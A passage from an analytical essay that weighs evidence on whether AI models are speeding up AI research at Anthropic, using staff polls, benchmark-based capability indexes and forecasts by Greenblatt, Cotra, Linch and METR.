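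An average over the whole period could hide a recent increase. In polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about 4x in March and about 12x in October. If both polls are right, this threefold rise meets the threshold only if the models gained no more than 7 ECI points over the same period, with labour as the only input, or 3.5 points with inputs weighted equally. At 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's models gained about 17 AECI points in those seven months. The two indexes have different scales, but the rise could meet the threshold only if an AECI point were worth less than half an ECI point.

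These results assume a return to research of 1. Sixfold yearly growth in efficiency implies a return of 1.63, which raises the limit for a tenfold rise in effort from 15 to 24 points and raises the limit with equal weights to 12. Labour alone might then meet the threshold, but labour combined with fixed compute still wouldn't. So Cotra's estimate could be correct without implying that progress is self-sustaining.

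Cotra and Linch think the acceleration will likely continue. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the gains compound, and Linch suggests that a twofold speed-up could soon become fourfold and then eightfold. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, and the published scores show only one change of pace so far. One doubling fits both a one-off speed-up and a compounding one, as in the invented series of two companies.

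### Forecasts and the outcome

Progress at Anthropic was faster than well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

Greenblatt had also doubted the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a fourfold uplift as AI being as useful as letting every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, and wrote that believing it would radically shorten the expected time until very advanced AI. On Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold speed-up of labour would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast if research compute stayed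 fixed.

METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's forecast, but METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3, the top of that forecast. The forecast therefore looks too low but isn't clearly refuted. Linch thinks that if current models speed up AI research this much, AI research may be more like mathematics than like running a business, since the models can solve very hard mathematical problems but can't run a medium-sized internet business. That would weaken Naam's argument that real research is much harder than benchmarks, but the inference depends on METR being right about the cause.

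### Which explanations the data exclude

If METR correctly interpreted records that the public can't see, faster growth in training compute was not the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. The scores of unreleased models make it unlikely that the acceleration was only a single jump at Mythos Preview, but a jump followed by a moderately steeper trend remains plausible. Google's report shows that a company doesn't necessarily speed up once AI writes most of its code.

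The speed-up could also reflect extra staff or experimental compute, a late benefit from reinforcement learning, or an unusually slow period before October 2025. Since AECI is built from benchmarks, longer reasoning on each task or closer tuning to the tests could have contributed too. A mix of these and real help from AI fits the evidence better than any single explanation. If AI is the main cause, no published evidence yet shows whether the speed-up is a one-off or the start of a self-sustaining one.
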